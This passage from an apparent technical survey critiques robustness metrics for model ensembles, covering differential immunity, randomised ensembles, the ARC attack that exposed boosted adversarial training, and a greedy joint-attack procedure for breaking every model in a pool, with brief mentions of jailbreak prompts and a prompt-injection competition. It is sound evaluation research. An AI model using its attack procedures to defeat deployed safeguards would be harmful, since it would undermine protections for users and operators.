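The formula gives 0.40 with the labels in *MTDeep* and 0.30 with the original labels, and neither matches the published 0.34. *MTDeep* concluded that the ImageNet pool was somewhat more immune than the MNIST pool, but with the original labels the two are nearly equal, at 0.30 and 0.29.

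The rates also measure slightly different things. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted the images whose predicted label changed, whether or not it had been right before the attack, while the MNIST rates are error rates. The difference is probably small for accurate networks, but it may still make a comparison to two decimal places unreliable.

### Where the score misleads

The formula uses only the highest and lowest success rates. Suppose one attack fools three models 90%, 90% and 0% of the time, and another fools them 90%, 0% and 0% of the time. Both attacks give a perfect score of 1, but if the system picks each model equally often, the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 30%. A pool of 100 models would still score 1 if an attack fooled 99 of them but never the last.

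Adding a weak model can improve a group's score. If an attack fools each of two models 50% of the time, the pair has a score of 0.02. Adding a third model that the attack always fools raises the score to 0.50, because the highest success rate is now 100%, even though the average success rate also rises, from 50% to 67%. With a fixed list of attacks, adding a model can never lower the score, however weak the model is.

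The choice of units matters too, because the formula adds 1 to rates that could equally be written as fractions. For the attack built on the MNIST CNN, fractions give (0.8837 − 0.6363 + 1) / (0.8837 + 1), or 0.66 instead of 0.29. No attack can score below 0.5 on this scale. Changing the units can even reverse a ranking:

| Rates on two models | Score in per cent | Score in fractions |
|---|---|---|
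| 90% and 30% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 10% and 6% | 0.45 | 0.95 |

A nearly harmless attack can also determine a pool's score. Sengupta and colleagues trained their three MNIST networks to resist the fast gradient sign method, then attacked them again. The attack built on the CNN now fooled the networks only 5.8%, 4.0% and 4.1% of the time. Because these rates are fairly even, the attack scores 0.41, the lowest of the four they tried, and that becomes the pool's score. An operator would worry more about another attack, which needs more computation and fooled one network on 40% of images, but it scored 0.76 and was tested on only 20 images.

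### Different attack lists give different scores

Testing an additional attack can lower a pool's differential immunity but never raise it. A researcher who tries two attacks will therefore tend to report a higher score than one who tries twenty on the same models.

The later MNIST experiment in Sengupta's thesis shows how much this can matter. It uses three methods to build attacks on each of three networks, nine attacks in all. The methods are a one-step gradient attack, a many-step gradient attack, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary and pushes the image across it. Applying the formula to each method separately gives:

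| Attacks in the list | Differential immunity |
|---|---|
| DeepFool only | 0.90 |
| Many-step only | 0.51 |
| One-step only | 0.20 |
| All nine | 0.20 |

DeepFool fools the network it was built on at least 96% of the time but rarely fools the other two, perhaps because it exploits the exact position of one network's boundary. The one-step attack, which takes by far the least computation of the three, shows that the networks do share weaknesses, but a researcher who tested only DeepFool would conclude that they had almost nothing in common. The many-step rates come from only 100 images each, so they are less precise than the others.

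One method can produce many attacks on the same network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five clearly different patterns for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images used to compute them. Each pattern could have a different lowest and highest rate across the other networks, but the ImageNet score includes only one pattern per network.

The score also depends on which models the attacks are built on. Sengupta and colleagues built every attack on a member of the pool. Such an attack usually works very well on that member, which raises the highest rate and therefore the score. An attack built on a model outside the pool doesn't raise the score in this way.

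Qian and colleagues tested a pool of six small networks against attacks built on five source models. Attacks built on the three source models that shared a design with members of the pool scored between 0.36 and 0.43. Those built on the two outside models, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, both scored 0.30. Adding them lowers the pool's differential immunity, although they fooled its members less often, 51% of the time on average compared with 56–60% for the other three.

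To compare two pools fairly, we would need to use the same attack methods, settings, effort and outside source models for both. Even then, attacks built on the members would differ between the pools. Published scores from different papers don't meet these conditions.

### Does a higher score mean a better defence?

Sengupta's thesis compares four pools by the accuracy gained from switching. The accuracies below assume that every image is adversarial and that the attacker uses the most effective attack on the list:

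| Pool | Differential immunity | Best single network | With switching | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 | 3.0% | 24.8% | 21.8 |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.0% | 23.7% | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 22.2% | 42.9% | 20.7 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.78 | 4.4% | 54.7% | 50.3 |

The general trend Sengupta sees towards larger gains with higher immunity depends almost entirely on the fourth pool. Across the first three pools, the score triples while the gains stay within 3 points of each other, and the ImageNet pool has the highest score of the three and the smallest gain. Sengupta points out that the same gain is more impressive on ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes instead of 10. The ImageNet row also uses the table with the swapped labels.

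Qian and colleagues made a longer series of measurements on one set of network designs. They trained small networks to imitate a large, robust one and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much of the large network's uncertainty the small ones learn to copy. They used the same formula for each attack but didn't take the minimum over attacks. As the temperature increased, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.38 and accuracy under attack rose from 27% to 48%.

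They concluded that greater diversity had made the defence more effective. But they also said that a higher temperature brings the small networks' decision boundaries closer to those of the robust network, so each network may have become harder to fool on its own. That would raise accuracy without any increase in diversity. Comparing each network's accuracy with the switching system's at every temperature would help separate the two effects.

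Differential immunity would be awkward to use in training because it depends on the success rates of finished attacks and, for each attack, on only two models. Qian and colleagues used gradient similarity in training instead.

### One attack, one configuration

Sengupta, Basu and colleagues (2020) use a stricter rule in *Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers*. They call a pool differentially immune only if each attack can cripple at most one configuration. Rates of 90%, 0% and 0% satisfy this rule, but rates of 90%, 90% and 0% don't. The rule is close to the original ideal in *MTDeep*, in which an attack that works on one network fails on all the others.

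In the grid problem, a power company uses sensors to detect failing transformers. A configuration is a set of sensors in which every transformer triggers a different combination, so the company can tell which one is failing. The company installs several configurations and activates one at a time. The attacker can disable one sensor. If no two configurations share a sensor, the attacker can damage only one of them.

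On a small test grid with five transformers and 40 possible sensor locations, the researchers found four separate sets of three sensors. Larger grids don't necessarily allow more sets:

| Test grid | Separate sensor sets | Chance of hitting the active set |
|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 4 | 25% |
| 89-bus | 21 | 5% |
| 118-bus | 2 | 50% |
| 2383-bus | 3 | 33% |

(A bus is a connection point in the grid.) The last column assumes that the company uses each set equally often. A pool that satisfies the strict rule therefore gets safer as it grows. The original score can't show this because it is already 1 when an attack cripples one of two sets. The protection costs money because the company has to install every set. It is also impossible if a transformer's signal reaches only one sensor location, since every set then needs that location and no two sets can be separate.

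Applying the rule to neural networks requires a cut-off for counting a network as crippled. With a cut-off of 50%, the MNIST pool fails badly because the attacks built on the CNN and the MLP each cripple all three networks, and the attack built on the HRNN cripples two. With a cut-off of 80%, the pool passes because each attack cripples only the network it was built on. Reporting the number of crippled networks at several cut-offs would be more informative than a single pass-or-fail result.

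The grid result is also a guarantee, because the attacker can disable only one sensor and the researchers can check every option. A test on neural networks can't give the same guarantee, since nobody can list every allowed change to an image.

### MorphStrata and time-series forecasting

Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, apply differential immunity to models that forecast temperature, electricity load and the energy use of household appliances. They make each pool of models by copying one trained model and adding random noise to the copies' weights. The noise affects all the weights in the baseline pool, but only one part of each copy, such as the attention layers, in the MorphStrata pool. They then train the copies on attacked inputs. For each forecast, they draw several copies at random and average their predictions.

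A forecast is never simply right or wrong, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace the success rate with the size of the forecast error. They also leave out both 1s:

*score = (highest error − lowest error) / highest error*

The score is the same whatever the scale of the errors, which solves the problem with units. The score reported for each test is the lowest over all attacks and perturbation limits. The measured distance between the copies' weights serves as a second indicator of diversity.

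The table below compares the two pools. The last column gives the number of perturbation limits, out of four, at which the MorphStrata pool had the lower forecast error. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) is a one-step attack, and BIM and PGD are many-step attacks.

| Data and attack | Change in weight distance | Score, baseline | Score, MorphStrata | MorphStrata more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
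| Temperature, FGSM | −2.8% | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature, BIM | +7.5% | 0.031 | 0.082 | 4 of 4 |
| Temperature, PGD | +0.8% | 0.127 | 0.053 | 0 of 4 |
| Electricity, FGSM | −7.5% | 0.016 | 0.150 | 1 of 4 |
| Electricity, BIM | −11.2% | 0.142 | 0.083 | 0 of 4 |
| Electricity, PGD | −0.6% | 0.064 | 0.022 | 3 of 4 |
| Appliances, FGSM | +34.2% | 0.013 | 0.018 | 4 of 4 |
| Appliances, BIM | +17.9% | 0.038 | 0.009 | 4 of 4 |
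| Appliances, PGD | +9.0% | 0.009 | 0.022 | 4 of 4 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that greater weight distance is associated with a better defence. The appliance data support this most clearly, since the pool with greater weight distance had lower error in all three tests. If we judge each test by the result at the majority of its perturbation limits, weight distance identifies the more accurate pool in seven of the nine tests, and differential immunity does so in five.

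This lead depends on how we compare the errors, though. If we average them over the four limits instead, the result of the electricity test with FGSM reverses and each measure is right six times. At the largest limit alone, each is right seven times. Nine tests on three datasets are too few to show which measure is better, especially as many of the differences are small and the scores have no margins of error.

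The score and the forecast error conflict most clearly in the temperature data under FGSM. The MorphStrata pool's score was about ten times the baseline's, but at the largest limit its forecast error was more than four times the baseline's and almost twice that of the undefended original model. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that adding noise to one part of the model can disrupt the long-range patterns it has learned from weather data. If this damaged some copies more than others, it would raise the highest error and therefore the score.

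A low score also means something different in forecasting. An attack has a success rate near zero against a classifier that resists it, so in the original formula an attack that never works scores 1. A forecasting model makes errors even without an attack, so if an attack does almost nothing and the copies forecast about equally well, the highest and lowest errors are nearly equal and the score is close to 0.

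This may have happened with the appliance data under BIM. When the perturbation limit rose fivefold, the MorphStrata pool's error rose only from 0.0781 to 0.0786, while the undefended model's error rose from 0.31 to 3.86. Yet the pool's differential immunity was only 0.009, the second lowest in the table. Measuring how much each copy's error increases under attack, instead of its total error, would avoid this problem.

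## Average-case and worst-case measures

Differential immunity takes the worst case over attacks, but for each attack it compares only two models. Other measures summarise the same outcomes differently, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two defences.

### What to average over

A robustness measure may have to summarise up to six things. For each of them, researchers can take an average or the worst case:

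| Summarised over | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of images on which a model fails | Whether it fails on any image at all |
| Perturbations | Error under random noise | Error under the most damaging allowed change |
| Attack methods | Mean success rate of the attacks on a list | Success rate of the best attack on the list |
| Models | Mean failure rate of the pool | Failure rate of the weakest member |
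| Pairs of models | Mean transfer rate or cosine | Score of the most similar pair |
| The defender's random draw | Expected failure rate | Failure whenever any model that might answer would fail |

Most measures combine the average case and the worst case. Adversarial risk takes the loss under the worst perturbation of each input, then averages it over the inputs. For a randomised ensemble, it averages the loss over the random choice of model before taking the worst perturbation.

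An attacker's success rate also depends on whether they can switch attacks between inputs. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images. An attacker who must use the same attack on every image succeeds 50% of the time, while an attacker who can choose an attack for each image always succeeds. A table that lists each attack's success rate separately shows only the 50% figure.

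### Why the order matters

If one attack always fools model A and never fools model B, and a second attack does the opposite, each model's worst-case attack success rate is 100%, and so is the average of those rates. But if the system picks between the models at random with equal probability, either attack succeeds only 50% of the time.

The average of the worst cases can never be lower than the worst average:

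*max over attacks of [average over models] ≤ average over models of [max over attacks]*

On each model, any given attack does no better than the attack that is worst for that model, so its average across the models can't exceed the average of their worst cases. The two averages are equal if that attack is the worst one for every model.

The nine success rates for the three MNIST networks give four different answers, depending on what the attacker knows and controls. Here the system draws each network equally often unless the attacker chooses it:

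| Summary of the nine rates | Result | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Average over networks and attacks | 68.9% | Picks one of the three attacks at random |
| Worst attack's average over networks | 75.5% | Picks the best attack without knowing which network will answer |
| Average of each network's worst attack | 92.3% | Knows which network will answer |
| Highest single rate | 98.0% | Can also choose the network |

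Keeping the draw secret therefore saves the operator about 17 percentage points, the difference between the second and third rows.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out the exact size of this effect for adversarial risk:

*risk of the random mix = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap*

The average risk weights each model by its selection probability. The matching penny gap for one input is the total selection probability of all the models that the attacker could fool individually, minus the largest total selection probability of models that a single perturbation can fool together. The name comes from matching pennies, a game in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match.

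Suppose the system draws one of three models with equal probability. For a given image, the attacker can fool each model with some perturbation, but the best single perturbation fools only two. An attacker who knows which model was drawn always succeeds, and one who doesn't know succeeds with probability 2/3, so the gap for that image is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. If one perturbation fools all three models, the gap is zero and the random draw doesn't help.

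### Choosing the mix with a game

A system doesn't have to draw its networks equally often. Sengupta and colleagues' preferred mix for MNIST uses the CNN 27.4% of the time, the MLP 6.1% and the HRNN 66.5%. Whether this is a good idea depends entirely on the summary:

| System | Average failure rate over the three attacks | Failure rate under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 55.4% | 88.4% |
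| Each network equally often | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Sengupta and colleagues' mix | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The systems rank in opposite orders in the two columns. An operator who expects the three attacks to be equally common should use the CNN alone, while one who expects the attacker to pick the most effective attack should use the mix.

Sengupta and colleagues found the mix by solving a game in which the defender moves first. The defender sets the selection probabilities, and the attacker watches the system for long enough to learn them, then picks the attack with the highest expected success rate. The defender anticipates this and looks for the probabilities that make the best attack as weak as possible:

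*minimise v, where for every attack: sum over networks of (selection probability × failure rate) ≤ v*

At the solution, each of the three attacks succeeds 70.8% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by preferring one of them. Any change in the probabilities that weakens one attack strengthens another.

The HRNN gets two-thirds of the draws, despite having the highest average failure rate of the three networks, because the CNN is very weak against its own attack and the HRNN fails much less often there. The HRNN's main weakness is the attack built on it. That attack fools the CNN only 25% of the time, so using the CNN for about a quarter of the draws offsets much of this weakness. The MLP makes little difference, since the best mix of the other two networks would fail 71.3% of the time without it.

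The full game also includes ordinary users. If a share *α* of inputs come from attackers, the defender maximises

*α × accuracy under the attacker's best attack + (1 − α) × accuracy on ordinary inputs*

With no attackers, the CNN alone is the best choice. It gets 99.1% of unaltered digits right, only 0.3 percentage points more than the mix. The mix does better than the CNN alone once attackers send more than about 2% of the inputs.

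A mix optimised for the worst case depends on the accuracy of the table used to compute it. On ImageNet, Sengupta and colleagues report 42% accuracy for the game's mix, a failure rate of 58%, but this figure comes from the table with the swapped labels. With the original labels, the attack built on VGG-19 fools the same mix 64.7% of the time. Drawing all six networks equally often gives a failure rate of 65.1% under the worst attack, so the optimisation barely reduced the failure rate.

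The results for the adversarially trained MNIST networks contain another mistake. Sengupta and colleagues report that their mix fails about 24% of the time and the CNN alone 20%. The mix can't be the game's solution, because the defender could choose the CNN alone and fail less often. Choosing the networks with equal probability would fail 23.3% of the time, so they probably reported that result instead. Based on their table, the best mix uses the CNN 60% of the time and the MLP 40%, and fails 16% of the time. Even this advantage over the CNN alone is uncertain, because they tried the attack that matters most on only 20 images.

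### When a random draw beats the better model

In the switching game, the attacker picks one attack from a list and uses it on every image. In adversarial risk, the attacker is much stronger and finds the worst allowed perturbation for each image separately. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved exactly when choosing randomly between two models helps against this stronger attacker.

Call the models' adversarial risks *r₁* and *r₂*. Let *s* be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either model, but never both with the same perturbation. A random draw has a lower risk than the better model if and only if

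*s > |r₁ − r₂|*

In that case, the best policy is to draw the two models equally often, which gives a risk of

*(r₁ + r₂ − s) / 2*

Otherwise, the defender can do no better than to use the more robust model every time.

Suppose the risks are 0.5 and 0.6, and *s* is 0.3. This is well above the difference of 0.1, so an equal draw helps and reduces the risk to 0.4. One set of 100 images that fits these figures is:

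| What the attacker can do | Images | Expected failures with an equal draw |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either model, but never both at once | 30 | 15 |
| Fool both with one perturbation | 10 | 10 |
| Fool only the first model | 10 | 5 |
| Fool only the second model | 20 | 10 |
| Fool neither | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40** |

If *s* were only 0.05, an equal draw would have a risk of 0.525, so the defender should use the first model alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that *s* is hard to increase in practice because attacks transfer between models.

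The formula follows from the matching penny gap. With an equal draw, the gap is one half on the images in the first row and zero on all the others, so the random draw reduces the average risk by *s*/2. An unequal draw can't do better than both the equal draw and the better single model. On the images in the first row, the attacker targets the model more likely to be drawn, so equal probabilities are best. On all the other images, the expected failure rate changes linearly with the probabilities, so the overall risk is lowest either at the equal draw or with one model used alone.

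For three models, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that an optimal mix for adversarial risk can always be found among ten: any one model alone, an equal draw from any two, an equal draw from all three, or one model half the time and the others a quarter each. Sengupta and colleagues' mix isn't among the ten because they solved a game against a more limited attacker.

Even with perfectly complementary weaknesses, a random draw can reduce the risk only so far. If we number the models from the most to the least robust, the risk of any random draw is at least

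*the smallest of r₁, r₂/2, r₃/3, …*

If two models have adversarial risks of 0.5 and 0.6, drawing at random between them can lower the risk to 0.3 at best. This happens only if the attacker can fool the second model on every input where they can fool the first, but can never fool both with the same perturbation. Five models with a risk of 0.5 each could in principle reach 0.1. If the second of two models has more than twice the risk of the first, drawing at random between them can't bring the risk below the first model's.

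An ensemble that picks one member at random can't have a higher risk than its weakest member. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that an ensemble that averages its members' scores doesn't have this guarantee, even if all the members are robust. The members' individual results therefore don't limit how badly an averaging ensemble can fail, though this doesn't make averaging worse in general.

### Failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared weakness

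The theorem depends on whether any single allowed perturbation fools both models. A transfer test checks only whether the perturbation built on one model also fools the other. A perturbation that fools both can exist even when those built on one model almost never fool the other.

Suppose that, for every image, 100 perturbations fool model A and 100 fool model B, but only five fool both. If an attack on A finds one of its 100 at random, the transfer rate to B is 5%. But a joint attack that looks for one of the five shared perturbations could succeed on every image, so *s* is zero and choosing a model at random gives no protection.

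*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) also distinguishes average-case from worst-case measures. It studies the best possible attacks on a defender who picks a classifier at random, and notes that one perturbation can sometimes fool all the classifiers, even though attacks on one may fail on the others.

The models that Yang and colleagues trained with DVERGE, their method for making models rely on different features, show how large the difference can be. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports tests of three such models on CIFAR-10. Attacks built on one model nearly always fooled that model, but the other two were each still about 87% accurate. If the attacker could only use such attacks, we would therefore expect a model drawn at random, with equal probability, to be right about 58% of the time.

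Under a joint attack with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was only 14.9%. If no perturbation ever fooled all three models, accuracy could not fall below 33%. For it to reach 14.9%, all three models must have failed on the same altered image in at least 55% of cases, including any images they already got wrong without the attack. The low transfer rates were real, but they didn't show that the models had separate weaknesses.

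The reverse inference is safer. If an attack built on A fools both A and B, a shared adversarial input exists for that image.

### The dispute over randomised ensembles

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) made an influential case for drawing models at random. They treated attack and defence as a game in which neither side has a fixed strategy that is best against the other. If the defender trains a classifier to resist the current best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. An attack designed to work on every classifier will be weaker against a particular classifier than an attack designed for that classifier.

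Pinot and colleagues proved that, for any fixed classifier, some random mix of classifiers has a lower worst-case score. The proof covers two classes and assumes an attacker who doesn't randomise and who is penalised for each input they change or for the size of the changes. Without the penalty, the attacker would have no reason to leave any input alone, even one the classifier already gets wrong. The researchers considered this unrealistic because attacking a self-driving car, for example, would mean altering every image its camera might receive on any trip.

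Pinot and colleagues' defence, boosted adversarial training (BAT), uses two models. The first is trained by standard adversarial training, and the second is trained on adversarial inputs made to fool the first. At test time, the system picks one of the two at random, usually the first. On CIFAR-10, the mix was 55% accurate under a many-step attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. They adapted the attack to the mix by having it maximise the two models' average loss, weighted by their selection probabilities.

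Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this adaptation had a serious flaw. Suppose two models are equally likely to answer, and their decision boundaries lie in perpendicular directions from the input, each at a distance of 0.8. A perturbation of length 1 can cross either boundary. But an attack on the average loss may move halfway between the two directions, which takes it only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither model. This input would be counted as fully robust, although an attacker can make the system fail half the time.

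They proposed an attack called ARC, which considers the models one after another and keeps track of the system's actual expected accuracy. On a BAT pair of ResNet-20 networks, the results were:

| System and attack | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Random draw, attack on the average loss | 61.1% |
| Same attack with ten random restarts | 63.0% |
| Random draw, ARC | 40.7% |
| First model alone, standard many-step attack | 45.7% |

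The defence had made the system less robust than its first model. Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same result on all four datasets and five network designs they tried. Running the original attack ten times from different starting points didn't reveal the problem, because every run had the same flaw. They also warn that, because of this flaw, training models to have dissimilar gradients can make a randomised ensemble look more robust than it is.

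Their later theorem shows why BAT was so unlikely to work. The second model has no robustness of its own, so its adversarial risk is 1, while the first model's is about 0.54. A random draw between them would help only if *s* exceeded 0.46. This means that for at least 84% of the images on which the attacker can fool the first model, there would have to be no perturbation that fools both models.

The lower limit on the risk is enough to show that the original measurement was wrong. If one of two models has a risk of 1 and the other has a risk above 0.5, choosing between them at random, with any probabilities, cannot give more than 50% accuracy under attack. The reported 61.1% was therefore impossible, as was the 55% in Pinot and colleagues' own test. With the selection probabilities that Dbouk and Shanbhag used, about 90% and 10%, the maximum is about 47%.

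Random draws can still help when all the models are robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method, BARRE, trains each new model on attacks against the whole mix so far. Under ARC, a random draw from five ResNet-20 networks was 47.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.0% for a single adversarially trained network. The gains were 3 to 4 percentage points for two larger architectures. A random draw from four ResNet-18 networks was about as accurate as averaging them (52.1% and 52.2%) and needed a quarter of the computation.

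These gains are small compared with what is theoretically possible. If all five ResNet-20 networks had the same risk as the single one, 0.58, the lower limit on the risk would be 0.12, but the measured risk was 0.53. Most of the networks' weaknesses must therefore be shared, or at least exploitable by a common perturbation.

The theoretical side of the dispute depends on what we compare the random draw with. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon et al., 2021) gives a simple example in favour of randomising. Half of the inputs lie at 0 and belong to class "minus". A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to class "plus". The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier outputs "plus" only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of +½.

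The attacker can make either classifier fail on every input, so each has a risk of 1. If the defender picks between them at random with equal probability, the risk falls to ¾, because the attacker can move an input at 0 left to fool the first classifier or right to fool the second, but not both. If the attacker had to commit first and always moved these inputs right, the defender could use only the first classifier and reduce the risk to ½. The attacker can avoid this by choosing left or right at random. Meunier and colleagues proved that when both sides can randomise, it doesn't matter who commits first.

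But a classifier that always answers "minus" has a risk of only ½ in this example. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, for any random mix there is a fixed classifier that is at least as robust. We can build it from the same models by setting a threshold on their weighted votes. Here, answering "plus" only when both classifiers do gives the classifier that always answers "minus".

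Drawing a model at random from a pool can give a lower risk than any single member and still a higher risk than another way of combining them. A random draw may still be useful if the operator can run only one model per input or has a restricted choice of models. In an example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but choosing between two of them with equal probability gives a risk of 1/4.

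With more than two classes, randomising can help even if the defender can use any classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) describes five inputs arranged in a ring, each from a different class. The attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point, where a fixed classifier can be right about only one of them. A fixed classifier can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, which gives a risk of 3/5. A randomised classifier can protect each input half the time, which lowers the risk to 1/2. In other constructed cases, the reduction in risk comes close to 1/2. These examples prove that such cases exist, but they don't show how often real data have this structure.

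### Which attackers justify a worst case

The worst case is the right measure for an attacker who knows the defence and can prepare in private. Someone with copies of all the models can try every attack on the list, discard the weak ones, and develop a joint attack, so they have no reason to use an average one. Attacks can also spread, so one skilled person may be enough to give everyone else the best one.

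Another weakness of averaging over attacks is that the result depends on which attacks researchers include. The CNN's average failure rate under the three MNIST attacks is 55.4%. Adding three attacks that never succeed would cut it to 27.7%, and adding a near-copy of the most damaging attack would raise it to 63.6%. Neither change would affect the worst-case failure rate.

An average is more appropriate when nobody chooses the attack to suit the target. A bank that sees the same types of fraud in the same proportions every month can weight each type by its frequency to calculate its expected losses. If it planned for the worst case, it would prepare for an attack that may never come, and might perform worse against common ones. If attackers chose among the three MNIST attacks at random, the operator would see 15 more failures per 100 attacked images with the mix than with the CNN.

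Averaging over inputs makes sense if all failures do about the same amount of harm and the operator handles many inputs. It is less suitable for an agent that can delete files or transfer money, because one successful attack may be enough. For example, the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the prompt-injection competition is a better measure of the typical attempt than of the best attacker.

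The average over a random draw has a similar limitation when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a system draws one of five models, and the attacker has an input that fools just one of them. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, but if the system makes a new draw each time, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that other researchers consider this kind of attacker, but they measured long-run average accuracy, which suits a system where each failure does limited damage.

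Worst-case measures are also noisier than averages. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, and we test each one on 20 images. The highest measured rate will be about 34% on average, because we pick the attack that happened to do best on those images. We can reduce this bias by testing more images, or by choosing the strongest attack on one half of the images and measuring its success rate on the other half. Chang and colleagues selected their strongest jailbreak prompts in a similar way.

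### The worst of the attacks tried

Apart from such sampling errors, a measured worst case can only understate the true one, because it covers only the attacks that someone ran. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) argues that adversarial training likewise protects only against the kinds of attack that developers anticipated, so a new kind may still succeed.

The defence in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. It splits a classifier into many small ones, each using only some of the input's features, and answers each query with a random subset of these classifiers. The paper assumes an attacker who sees only the predicted labels and uses one particular search method, and it evaluates the defence by how many queries this attacker needs.

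The number of queries is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort if queries are expensive or likely to attract attention. But the search probes for the decision boundary, and a random draw makes the answers near the boundary inconsistent. That inconsistency could raise the number of queries even if the models still share most of their weaknesses. An attacker who repeats each query and takes the most common answer, or who builds the attack on a model of their own, might need far fewer. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues say that researchers could test the defence against other query-based attacks, which would help show whether the increase is specific to this search method.

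The figures for BARRE have the same limitation, since they rely on ARC. Researchers are still developing attacks specifically for randomised ensembles, and *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) introduces one. A stronger attack could reduce BARRE's measured accuracy, just as ARC did for BAT. It could also reduce the accuracy of the single models in the comparison, so we would need to run it on both before drawing conclusions about the gain.

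## How many attacks it takes to break a group of models

The best single attack may leave some models in a pool unbroken. An attacker can then build a second attack for those models, and a third for any that still remain. Systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues introduced in October 2026, measures how many attacks this takes.

### The definition and its curve

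Take one input, such as a photograph or a harmful request. Each allowed change to it breaks some of the models in the pool, perhaps none. If the pool has *M* models and the attacker wants to break at least *τ* of them, then

*k = smallest number of changed inputs that together break at least τ models*

*SAR = average over inputs of k / M*

If no set of changed inputs breaks *τ* models, the score for that input is 1.

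Suppose a pool has six models, A to F, and an attacker has four attacks for a particular request. Here are two possible lists of what the attacks break:

| Attack | Breaks, in list 1 | Breaks, in list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | D, E, F | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, B, D | A, B, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, F |

In both lists, every attack breaks half the pool and every model falls to at least one attack. But in list 1, attacks 1 and 2 together break all six models. In list 2, the attacker needs all four attacks, because C, D, E and F each fall to only one attack, a different one for each model.

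Varying the share of the pool that the attacker wants to break gives a curve:

| Models to break | Attacks needed, list 1 | SAR | Attacks needed, list 2 | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |

The two lists are equally dangerous if the concern is losing two-thirds of the pool, and they differ only if at least one or two models must survive. A SAR figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of the pool it refers to.

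SAR counts attacks separately for each input. If one attack per request breaks the whole pool, SAR is 1/*M* whether the attacker can reuse the same attack for every request or has to build a new one each time, even though building new ones takes far more work.

### Estimating the number of attacks

Finding the fewest attacks that break every model is a set cover problem, where the goal is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every item. Here the items are models, and each attack corresponds to the set of models it breaks. If the attacks only need to break a chosen share of the models, it is a partial set cover problem. Both problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

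A pool of six models has only 63 possible non-empty sets of broken models, so given a list of attacks and the models each one breaks, a computer can almost instantly find the smallest set of attacks that together break all six. The main difficulty is that nobody has a complete list, because researchers must build and run an attack to learn which models it breaks.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which builds the attacks as it goes and always tries to break as many models as possible with the next one:

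1. Build a joint attack against all the models in the pool.
2. Record which models it breaks and set them aside.
3. Build a new joint attack against only the remaining models, and repeat.
4. If a joint attack breaks none of the remaining models, attack one of them on its own.
5. Stop after breaking the chosen share of the pool, or when there are no models left to try.

The estimate is the number of successful attacks divided by the size of the pool.

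A greedy search can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose we add a fifth attack to list 1 that breaks B, C, D and E. The search picks it first because it breaks the most models, leaving A and F unbroken. No attack on the list breaks both A and F, so the search uses three attacks when two would be enough.

If an attacker greedily picks a fixed number of attacks from a known list, those attacks break at least 63% as many models as the best possible picks would. As *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, no fast method can guarantee a higher share unless P = NP. In the example with five attacks, the first two greedy picks break five models out of six, or 83% of the best possible result.

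For SAR, the share of models is fixed and the number of attacks varies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that the greedy estimate *k_est* then satisfies

*k ≤ k_est ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) × k*

provided that some set of attacks can break *τ* models. Here *α* describes the quality of the joint attack. The attack always breaks at least a share *α* of the number of remaining models that the best allowed input would break.

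To see why, suppose the search still has to break *r* more models. Together, the *k* best attacks break at least *r* of the remaining models, so at least one of them breaks *r/k* or more. The joint attack breaks at least *α* times as many, so each step multiplies *r* by at most *1 − α/k*. After about *(k/α) ln τ* steps, *r* is below one and must be zero, since it is a whole number.

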